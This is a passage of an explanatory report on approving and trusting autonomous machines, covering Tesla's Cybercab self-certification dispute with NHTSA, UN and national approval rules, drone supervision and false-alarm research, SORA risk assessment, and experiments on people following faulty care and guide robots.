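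Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is a test of this arrangement. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in it in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after telling NHTSA that the cars met all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit dated the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers about 1,000 vehicles. A central issue is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the car.

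A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests, which CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes. In one, NHTSA quotes the federal brake standard ("The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control") and asks how a car with no pedal meets it. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla attached temporary controls to certify the cars and, if so, how removing them is consistent with the ban on disabling required safety equipment. The order does not establish that Tesla attached such controls. Tesla must also hand over any evidence that the cars fail a standard, including tests that it considers invalid, and a company officer must swear that the answers are complete and accurate.

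Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the reply consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA can read the full reply, but passengers can't and so have no way to judge Tesla's reasoning.

Tesla's position has some merit, because a brake pedal would add no safety to a car whose passengers should never press it, and both sides agree that nobody wrote the standards with driverless cars in mind. But the law already lets a maker ask NHTSA for an exemption in such cases. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox also certified its own vehicle without human controls, in 2022. NHTSA investigated, and after about two years of stalemate Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026, according to Axios'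 *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). The law limits Zoox to 2,500 of these vehicles a year. Tesla wants to build millions of Cybercabs, so if its self-certification stands, it will avoid a limit that binds a competitor with a similar car.

The rules may change before the dispute is settled. NHTSA has announced work on eight sets of changes, including to the rules on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lights and mirrors, but the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. The Chinese news report *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (凤凰网, 3 December 2026) quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as hoping to issue final rules soon. NHTSA has proposed amendments to six standards so far. One amendment would allow turquoise lamps that show other road users when a car is driving itself. The audit had produced no further public result by 3 December, and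 Tesla had extended the service to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December.

The new rules would determine whether a car needs a pedal, but not whether it drives safely. NHTSA is developing its first standard for driving competence with an industry consortium linked to SAE International. The tests would use movable vehicles and dummy pedestrians to recreate complex traffic, and the agency has tried junction scenarios with several companies it has not named. Until such a standard exists, a Cybercab could meet every federal rule and still drive badly. States can restrict how companies operate their cars, as California did with Waymo on the freeways.

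### Type approval and the UN rules

Under type approval, an authority checks a design before the maker can sell it. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum in Geneva voted for the first international rules on fully driverless systems. The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation that countries with different legal systems, including the United States, can build into their own law.

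UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

- an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life
- credible test methods, including simulations that the maker has shown to be realistic
- monitoring and reporting after the cars go into service
- a device that stores safety data for investigators
- driving at least as good as that of a competent human

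The last requirement is stricter than matching the average driver, but nobody publishes a crash rate for competent drivers, so an authority can't just compare crash rates. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance threshold and emphasise the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March that they depend more on the company's safety management, safety case and later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

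The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to draft Regulation 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. Authorities will also have to wait for detailed guidance on how to interpret the regulation, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

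The European Union has had a type approval for driverless systems since 2022, but with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards lifting that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. Its tests are much more concrete than the UN rules. Testers place an object behind a curve, at the foot of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, and the car has to stop for it each time. Such a list is feasible for a car park, though not for a whole city, because a car park contains few kinds of situation and the car can stop almost at once.

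### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving on top of approval of the vehicle. Ministers must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat is not liable for driving offences while the car is driving itself. The act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself, or to give the authorities false safety information, the kind of conduct that ended Cruise's permits in California. Much of this depends on secondary legislation. In 2025 the government planned to begin small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

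China approves vehicles before sale too. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, one for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour and the other for expressways in Beijing at up to 80. In January 2026 China's representative told the UN working group that the country was preparing a national rule based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A car with UN approval may therefore need changes or further tests before it can be sold in China.

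| Route | Who decides before sale | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer | In force; changes for cars without controls still pending |
| UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| European Union | A national approval authority | In force, with a cap of 1,500 a year per type outside valet parking |
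| Great Britain | Government authorisation, on top of vehicle approval | Act passed in 2024; full system planned for late 2027 |
| China | The industry ministry | Conditional Level 3 approvals; detailed national rule in preparation |

### Does a certificate earn users' trust?

A certificate could spare passengers from judging a safety case themselves. The best recent experiment on whether people respond to one comes from finance. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. The adviser was software with no quality assurance for one group, software certified by TÜV (which Germans know for car inspections) for another, software mathematically proven to work correctly for a third, and a certified human for the last.

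Formal verification proves that a property of the software holds for every possible input, instead of testing a sample. It could show, for example, that the software never recommends a risky portfolio to a risk-averse client.

| | No assurance | Certified | Formally verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
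| How well people felt they understood the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust in the software. People invested slightly more with the verified adviser (a median of €65,000, compared with €50,000 for the other two software advisers), but the differences were not statistically significant. The verified adviser's only clear gain was that people felt they understood it better. Whether the investment then made or lost money had a much larger effect on trust, which fits the earlier finding that people judge machines mainly by performance.

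The wording may partly explain the null result. The researchers told the certified group that certification did not ensure that the software functioned correctly, and told the verified group that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. These statements were accurate, but they may have cancelled out the reassurance. The stakes were also only imaginary money, whereas a robotaxi passenger risks physical harm. The study gives reason to doubt that a safety label would win over the sceptics in Los Angeles, but it doesn't rule that out.

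Earlier findings on whether labels increase trust are mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite studies in which labels had no effect and one in which a seal on shopping websites increased trust. They also cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser, so people may value certificates in principle more than they respond to them. In another study, shoppers took a seal that covered a website's business and security practices as a sign that its products were good. A robotaxi passenger could similarly mistake a declaration about brakes and mirrors for proof that the vehicle drives well.

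How much trust a certificate deserves depends on how often the process would reject an unsafe vehicle. Suppose companies submit 100 driverless systems, and 80 are safe enough.

| Process | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Chance that an approved system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Catches half of the unsafe ones | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 88% |
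| Catches nine in ten of the unsafe ones | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 97% |

A passenger who learns only that a car is "certified" can't tell which row of the table applies, and if it is the first, she has learned nothing. Regulators could help by publishing what they tested, for which operating domain, and how many applications they refused or sent back. Tesla's one-sentence reply gives the public none of this information about the Cybercab.

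### Paperwork, chosen evidence and stretched regulators

Critics of safety cases worry that companies will write them to satisfy an assessor and then forget them. This happened with a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe. A driverless-car company with millions of uneventful miles could make the same assumption. No standard can make engineers look hard for ways their own product might kill someone, but independent assessors and continued monitoring reduce the risk if their findings can lead to a case being reopened.

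The manufacturer also chooses much of the evidence. The European valet-parking rules define the test object as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and let the manufacturer specify it. Read literally, this rule means that a system that can't detect a toddler would be tested with a larger dummy. A good approval authority would notice, since it sets the pass criteria and can require additional scenarios, but the manufacturer still makes the first choice. Companies' published statistics have the same weakness. Senator Markey's office (2026), in a letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation, accuses Tesla of promoting Full Self-Driving with misleading and incomplete safety figures. NHTSA's demand that Tesla disclose unfavourable Cybercab tests under oath is a good way to counter selective evidence. The UN rules' data recorders could also help if authorities can obtain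 the recordings without relying on the company to select them.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer. A brake inspector can measure stopping distance on a test track, but someone assessing a safety case has to notice that two detectors may fail in the same rain. The UN Regulation sets competence requirements for approval authorities, but when Switzerland asked whether these also apply to countries that accept another country's approval, Britain's representative explained that they apply only to the authority that grants it. This saves small countries from duplicating the work, but one lenient or overstretched authority could let a weak safety case into many markets, and manufacturers have an incentive to seek out such an authority. Common guidance should narrow the differences between authorities once it exists. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems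 Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not the technology's "definitive validation".

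## Drones and the people who supervise them

A drone's operator is never aboard, so whoever approves a flight also has to judge how well a person can supervise the aircraft from a distance. Operators rely on the camera and sensors, without the noise and movement that would alert a pilot in the cockpit. Video and commands also take time to travel. If video takes one second to reach the operator and a command takes another to return, a drone flying at 60 miles an hour travels about 176 feet before it responds, even if the operator reacts instantly. If the link fails, the drone has to follow a preprogrammed plan, such as flying home.

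The danger from drones is mostly to people on the ground and in other aircraft. Unlike a robotaxi passenger, who accepts some risk by getting in, someone gardening under a delivery route has not agreed to the risk.

### One operator, several aircraft

A drone that flies itself most of the time leaves its operator free to supervise others. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, called fan-out. It depends on how long each robot can work unattended (neglect time, NT) and how long it then needs the operator's attention (interaction time, IT):

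Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

If a drone flies unattended for 49 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out, or the number of drones one person can supervise, is 50. But this assumes that the drones need help one after another. If each of 50 drones needs help at random 2% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. With ten drones, the figure is 1.6%, or about ten minutes in a ten-hour shift.

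Even that may be optimistic, because drones in the same area can need help at the same time. A sudden squall could affect all ten, much as the San Francisco blackout led many Waymos to request help from the same remote staff. A safe limit therefore depends more on the peak demand for help than on the average.

Trust affects the calculation through neglect time. An operator who trusts a drone too much leaves it alone for longer than it can safely fly unattended, while one who trusts it too little keeps checking it and can manage fewer aircraft. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that designers need models to predict how changes to the team or the system will affect overall performance.

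Supervising drones also differs from the standard laboratory test of vigilance, in which people watch a single display. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, points out that someone supervising several drones has to switch between subtasks with help from automation. Much of that help comes from alarms, which signal where the operator should look next.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). Joachim Meyer divided people's dependence on alarms into compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is getting on with other work while it is silent. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, to cover letting a machine do any task.

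Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens applied the distinction between compliance and reliance to drones in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Their model predicts that false alarms mainly weaken compliance, because people learn to ignore or double-check alarms. It also predicts that misses mainly weaken reliance, because people start watching the gauges themselves and neglect their other tasks. They tested this in two simulator experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants handled system failures worse when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

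A related experiment tracked where pilots looked. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone to a series of targets and inspect them with its camera. The pilots also searched for small camouflaged targets on the way and watched a set of gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers described as 60% reliable. One of these alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

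| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of looking time on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Most of the results fit the model. When busy, pilots with the false-alarm-prone system took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with about 4 seconds for pilots with either of the other two alarms. Wickens and colleagues estimate that the slower pilots then spent another 7.5 seconds checking that the alarm was real. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked promptly when it sounded, but they spent more time watching the gauges and found fewer camouflaged targets, though the difference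 in targets found could be due to chance.

Busy pilots with either unreliable alarm detected fewer failures than pilots with no alarm at all. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

Unexpectedly, pilots with the false-alarm-prone system watched the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect one, although their system missed only one failure. False alarms seemed to have weakened reliance as well as compliance.

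### Why false alarms do wider damage

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range 40 times in 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but caught only eight failures.

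Misses affected only reliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, people responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with a perfect aid. With the false-alarm-prone aid they took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.91 seconds for people with no aid on comparable trials.

False alarms also affected what people did when the alarm was silent. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so people could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even before any alarm, they controlled the joystick clearly worse than people with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. They controlled it no better than people whose aid missed most failures, so false alarms did more harm overall than misses.

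Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to regard the whole system as error-prone, without distinguishing between the two kinds of error. The number of alarms may also matter. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and eight for the miss-prone one. Someone who expects an alarm nine times out of ten has a reason to look at the gauge early, even if she trusts the aid when it is silent. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility, but point out that people's decisions were slower, whereas looking early should have made them faster.

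### An accurate detector whose alarms are mostly false

In that experiment the gauge failed in half of the trials. Real conflicts between a drone and another aircraft are much rarer, so even an accurate detector may give mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example of warnings to drivers. Let p be the chance of a conflict on a given flight, h the chance that the detector catches a conflict, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm on a flight without one. The share of alarms that are true is:

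True share = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that one flight in 1,000 involves a conflict, and that a detector catches 99% of conflicts and gives a false alarm on 4.7% of other flights. The share of alarms that are true is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.047 × 0.999), or about 2%. The other 98% are false, even though the detector is right on 95% of flights.

The designer can reduce false alarms by making the detector require stronger evidence, but it will then miss more conflicts. The table shows the same detector at three settings. It assumes that the detector's readings for conflicts and for safe flights form bell curves of equal width, with their centres four standard deviations apart.

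| Per 100,000 flights | Sensitive setting | Middle setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts caught, out of 100 | 99 | 90 | 50 |
| Conflicts missed | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | About 4,700 | About 330 | About 3 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 2% | 21% | 94% |

According to Wickens and colleagues, designers have usually preferred sensitive settings. That makes sense if each error is considered separately, because a missed conflict can kill someone and a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. But false alarms also slow operators' response to the next real alarm. If operators ignored half of the alarms at the sensitive setting, they would act on only about 50 of the 100 conflicts, as few as at the strict setting.

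In the students' experiment, 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true, and people still double-checked them. An operator whose alarms are true only 2% of the time has a much better reason to check first. Her slow response may reflect well-calibrated trust, so telling her to obey every alarm would not be a good remedy. A better sensor would help by separating the two bell curves further. The drone could also move out of the way by itself, which is reasonable if a needless manoeuvre uses only a little battery power.

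### What trained pilots do

Most of these experiments used students in simple simulations, but the US Army aviators in Ranes and colleagues' experiment had an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Their stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation. Using it helped them, with task scores about one point higher for each extra 10 percentage points of time the automation was on. But they did not report a lower workload, perhaps because they kept watching the automation while it worked.

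The aviators kept automation on for longer when they had chosen it themselves than when they had accepted a prompt. Ranes and colleagues conclude that operators' sense of control matters. Timing could also explain some of the difference. The prompts appeared only after performance had slipped, so the aviators had less of the five-minute trial left to use the automation. They were also doing computer tasks with a joystick and mouse, which is very different from flying.

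The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014, provides evidence from real aircraft. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, much like the runtime guards proposed for cars, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of the dive that followed.

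*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons et al., 2016) examined why test pilots came to trust the system. The pilots valued that it did not activate needlessly and that its recovery manoeuvre was similar to the one they would have chosen. Training that demonstrated the system's reliability also helped them trust it.

An automatic system can avoid false alarms more easily than a warning can. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it and react, and at that point many diving pilots are still planning to pull up. Auto-GCAS can wait until almost the last moment, when a pilot who is still diving is probably unconscious or disoriented. It can therefore catch real emergencies without interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose.

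Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found that they generally trusted the system. Few could have based this trust on their own emergencies, since a pilot may fly for years without needing the system. Stories about pilots it had saved were also evidence, but they can't show how often it would fail.

In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), Lyons and colleagues found that novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did, but had a greater potential for complacency. Experience therefore seems to make a difference that trust ratings don't measure. Both groups' answers were self-reported, so the study doesn't show that novices flew less carefully.

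It is unclear how far these findings apply to drones. A fighter pilot feels the aircraft pull up, can usually tell whether the manoeuvre was necessary, and may die if the system fails. A drone operator sees an unexpected climb on a screen and may not know what caused it.

### Approving a flight by its risk

A small drone photographing a remote field needs less proof of safety than a large one over a city. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS, is a method for deciding how much proof each operation needs. *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, introduced SORA version 2.5 in Europe.

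EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets safety targets with the aim that drones pose no greater risk to outsiders than crewed aviation does. Drones should cause fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours. They should have fewer than one mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and fewer than one per billion hours where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

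The method has ten steps, which work roughly as follows:

1. The operator describes the planned flights and gives the drone a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on its size, its speed and how many people live below.
2. Precautions that make a death less likely, such as a parachute, can lower the class. If it is still above 7, the flight needs fuller certification like that of a crewed aircraft.
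3. The operator assigns an air risk class from a to d, based on how often the drone is likely to meet other aircraft. Flying at quiet times or in restricted airspace can lower it, and the drone needs a way to avoid the aircraft that remain.
4. The ground and air classes together determine the required level of assurance, from I to VI.
5. The operator shows how the drone will stay out of neighbouring areas, and gathers evidence on 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as design, maintenance, training and human error. A higher level of assurance demands stronger evidence.

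One example is a drone two metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres a second and a parachute good enough to lower its ground risk class by two.

| | Farmland, 30 people per sq km | Suburb, 3,000 people per sq km |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class at first | 4 | 6 |
| Ground risk class with the parachute | 2 | 4 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Required assurance | II | IV |

The same drone therefore needs stronger evidence to fly over the suburb. SORA ties assurance to how often an operator may lose control of the drone. If that happened once every 1,000 flight hours, the operator would meet the ground target only if no more than one loss in 1,000 killed someone. The operator could meet the target by losing control less often, flying over fewer people or making a crash less deadly.

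SORA sets numerical targets, which are easier to challenge than a general promise of safety, but they count only deaths and do not yet cover collisions between two drones. They also limit the rate of deaths, not the total, so if a million drones each flew for an hour a week, they could kill up to 52 people a year on the ground and still meet the target.

EASA expects people who take part in an operation to accept its risk through informed consent. The method's numerical targets protect all other people, who are not asked for their consent.

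### Flying out of sight

In Europe, flying a drone beyond visual line of sight usually requires an authorisation based on a risk assessment such as SORA, though for some low-risk flights the operator need only declare that the flight follows a standard scenario. Countries are still moving to the new version, SORA 2.5. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) allowed applications under the old version until the end of March 2026. Norwegian authorisations last two years, so some based on the old version could remain valid into 2028.

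American operators need a waiver or exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a small drone out of sight, which the normal rules prohibit. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report from GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. Most rely on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their GPS position at least once a second and a receiver on the drone or on the ground picks up the signal.

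Many gliders, balloons, crop dusters and low-flying helicopters do not have to broadcast their position, and an operator who relies on ADS-B alone gets no warning of those that don't. In the alarm model, this is a miss, and it will recur with these kinds of aircraft however well the receiver works. Pilots' representatives told GAO that adding cameras, microphones or ground radar would be safest, though extra equipment can make a drone heavier.

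The FAA proposed rules in August 2025 that would replace case-by-case waivers with permits for lower-risk operations and certificates for higher-risk ones. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones could fly at up to 400 feet and weigh up to 1,320 pounds. They could fly over people, but not over large open-air crowds, and restrictions would tighten as population density rises. Under a certificate, a "flight coordinator" would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, without needing a pilot's licence. The proposal sets no general limit on how many drones one person may supervise, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several at once case by case. Judging each plan separately is sensible because the safe number depends so much on the drones and the weather, but the agency would need good evidence about operators' attention.

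The most contentious part of the proposal concerns right of way. Small drones must currently yield to all other aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that the proposal would sometimes require a crewed aircraft to yield to a drone if the aircraft does not broadcast its position. Crewed aircraft would still have the right of way when using airports or heliports, in the airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

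The change would encourage pilots to fit a transmitter, which would make the drones' receivers more useful. But a crop-duster pilot without one would have to spot and avoid a drone that may be only a few feet wide. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026. A month later, GAO found that the agency had no specific milestones for developing two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. On 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline, the final rule was still under government review.

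### Accidents and the people below

Delivery drones have failed in some of the same ways as driverless cars. In December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed at a test site in Oregon after faulty altitude readings in light rain led their software to shut off the motors in mid-air. A software update had made the sensors more prone to such errors. In October 2025, two of the company's drones flew into the same crane in Arizona, one after the other, much as two Waymos had hit the same towed truck. Nobody was seriously hurt, and Amazon added checks for obstacles such as cranes and resumed deliveries within days.

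In a 2021 survey for the European Union's aviation safety agency, 83% of about 3,700 residents of six urban areas were initially positive about drones and air taxis, though most had no experience of either. Safety and noise were leading concerns. In a listening test for the same study, people found drone sounds more annoying than familiar city sounds at the same volume.

Living under a flight path may change people's minds about drones, as it did for residents of College Station, Texas, who complained about the noise of Amazon's drones. Better safety evidence would not resolve that complaint. SORA does not cover privacy or environmental effects, so residents who object to cameras or constant noise overhead have to rely on other laws for protection.

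## Care robots and smart homes

Unlike a delivery drone, which passes by in seconds, a care robot or bedroom sensor may stay with the same person for years, and in that time the person can change more than the machine. A woman who uses a medication dispenser sensibly at 78 may have dementia at 82. The dispenser works as well as before, but she can no longer spot its mistakes, so trust that was once well calibrated has become overtrust.

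*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes how much the setting matters. A care home usually has staff who can reset a stuck robot, and its rooms are fairly alike. In a private flat, visits may be far apart, and the person who has to restart the robot may be the one who needs its help. Pets and moved furniture get in a robot's way, and household noise can drown out a spoken command. Many users also have poor hearing, sight or memory.

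A face and a friendly voice encourage people to become attached to a robot, but they do not show how well it works. A hidden radar unit meant to detect falls gives the resident almost no evidence of how well it works until somebody falls.

### What people use in 2026

| Type of machine | What people depend on it to do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting and physical help | Bear a person's weight, feed or move them without injury | Care homes use hoists and some powered transfer aids; robots that do this on their own are mostly in research |
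| Delivery and cleaning | Bring the right item, avoid people | Some hospitals use delivery robots; robot vacuums are common in homes |
| Companions and reminders | Talk, comfort, prompt | On sale, and some care homes use them; versions built on large language models are mostly in trials |
| Monitoring | Notice a fall or a change in routine | Fall alarms, door sensors and cameras are widely available |

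More than 50 million Roombas have worked in private homes, according to Pagliarani and colleagues. Machines that handle people are much rarer. The anthropologist James Wright reports that only about 10% of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions surveyed in 2019 had introduced any care robot. Wright also watched staff at one Japanese care home try a lifting robot and give it up within days because it was cumbersome and slow. If they were right about how long it took, they did not trust the robot less than it deserved.

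Physical help also demands more of the robot, because it can't lift someone without touching them. Pagliarani and colleagues express the safety margin as 1 − F/Fₘₐₓ, where F is the contact force and Fₘₐₓ is the most force that the person can safely bear in that situation. If a robot arm presses with 80 newtons on someone whose limit is 100, the margin is 0.2. For a frail person whose limit is 60, the same push gives a margin of −0.33, a third over the limit. A test on healthy volunteers would not reveal that the push is unsafe for the frail person.

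Companion robots have improved most in conversation. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews robots that use large language models and similar systems. In one geriatric day-care unit, successive improvements, including a language model, raised a robot's usability score from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. However, older adults in Sweden who talked to another such robot experienced frequent interruptions, incoherent replies and outdated information. Most of the evidence concerns engagement and participation, and little of it shows that the robots improve health. Few of the studies systematically report how the robots fail or when a carer should step in.

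A more lifelike machine can be harder to use. Qiu and colleagues describe a comparison of a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a physical robot in dementia care. People talked readily to all three but found the robot more mentally demanding because they had to remember its name to address it.

### Following a faulty robot

Two well-known experiments tested whether people would do what a robot told them after watching it make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes one, in which Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire. They asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it entered the wrong room first and went around in circles. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

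Smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The other 16 took part in smaller tests of different failures. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. That means 11 of the 16 people in the smaller tests followed it. Some followed it even when it directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

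*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 40 people came to a house, one at a time, for lunch with a supposed friend. The friend was out, and the friend's robot met them instead. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out their choices wrongly and sometimes drove the wrong way. It then asked participants in both groups to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and pick up the friend's laptop, and it gave them the password to log in.

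In the study described in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), people rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy but complied with it about as often, though a sample of 40 could easily hide a modest difference. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40, across both groups, poured juice into soil at the robot's request. According to the 2015 paper, compliance depended significantly on the kind of request, such as whether its effects could be reversed. For example, a letter can be taken back out of a bin, unlike juice poured into soil.

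### Overtrust or obedience?

Both experiments measured compliance, and people can comply with a machine they don't trust. Salem and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions. The researchers classed the answers of 26 of the 40 participants as "autopilot mode", meaning they had just followed instructions. Eight referred to being in an experiment or said they would not normally act that way, and six expressed regret. A few mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

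Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, challenge the usual reading of the fire experiment. They described or showed people robots making three requests and, without mentioning trust, asked them why they would comply. In one study of 50 people, 94% said they would follow a robot in a fire, 32% would unplug another robot's cable and 26% would hand over identification. A typical explanation for following in the fire was "my only option is to follow". Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that compliance indicates trust only when people feel at risk and free to refuse. By that standard, handing over identification is a better test than a fire. Their participants only imagined what they would do, though, and people predict their own behaviour imperfectly.

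Robinette's volunteers may also have overlooked the other way out. According to Washburn and colleagues, only about a third of them noticed the doorway they had entered by. Washburn's team tested this kind of inattention in a university library, where students followed a parcel robot that stopped beside an emergency exit. Students noticed the door in 6 of 14 trials when the robot used only sounds, and in none of 6 when it spoke. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an engaging guide can draw attention away from exit signs.

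In another part of the library experiment, the robot stopped in front of an alarmed emergency exit, and nobody opened the door. The robot had only beeped or waited, and participants weren't sure what they were supposed to do, so this may not be evidence against overtrust. The three people who saw it nudge the door all decided it was malfunctioning.

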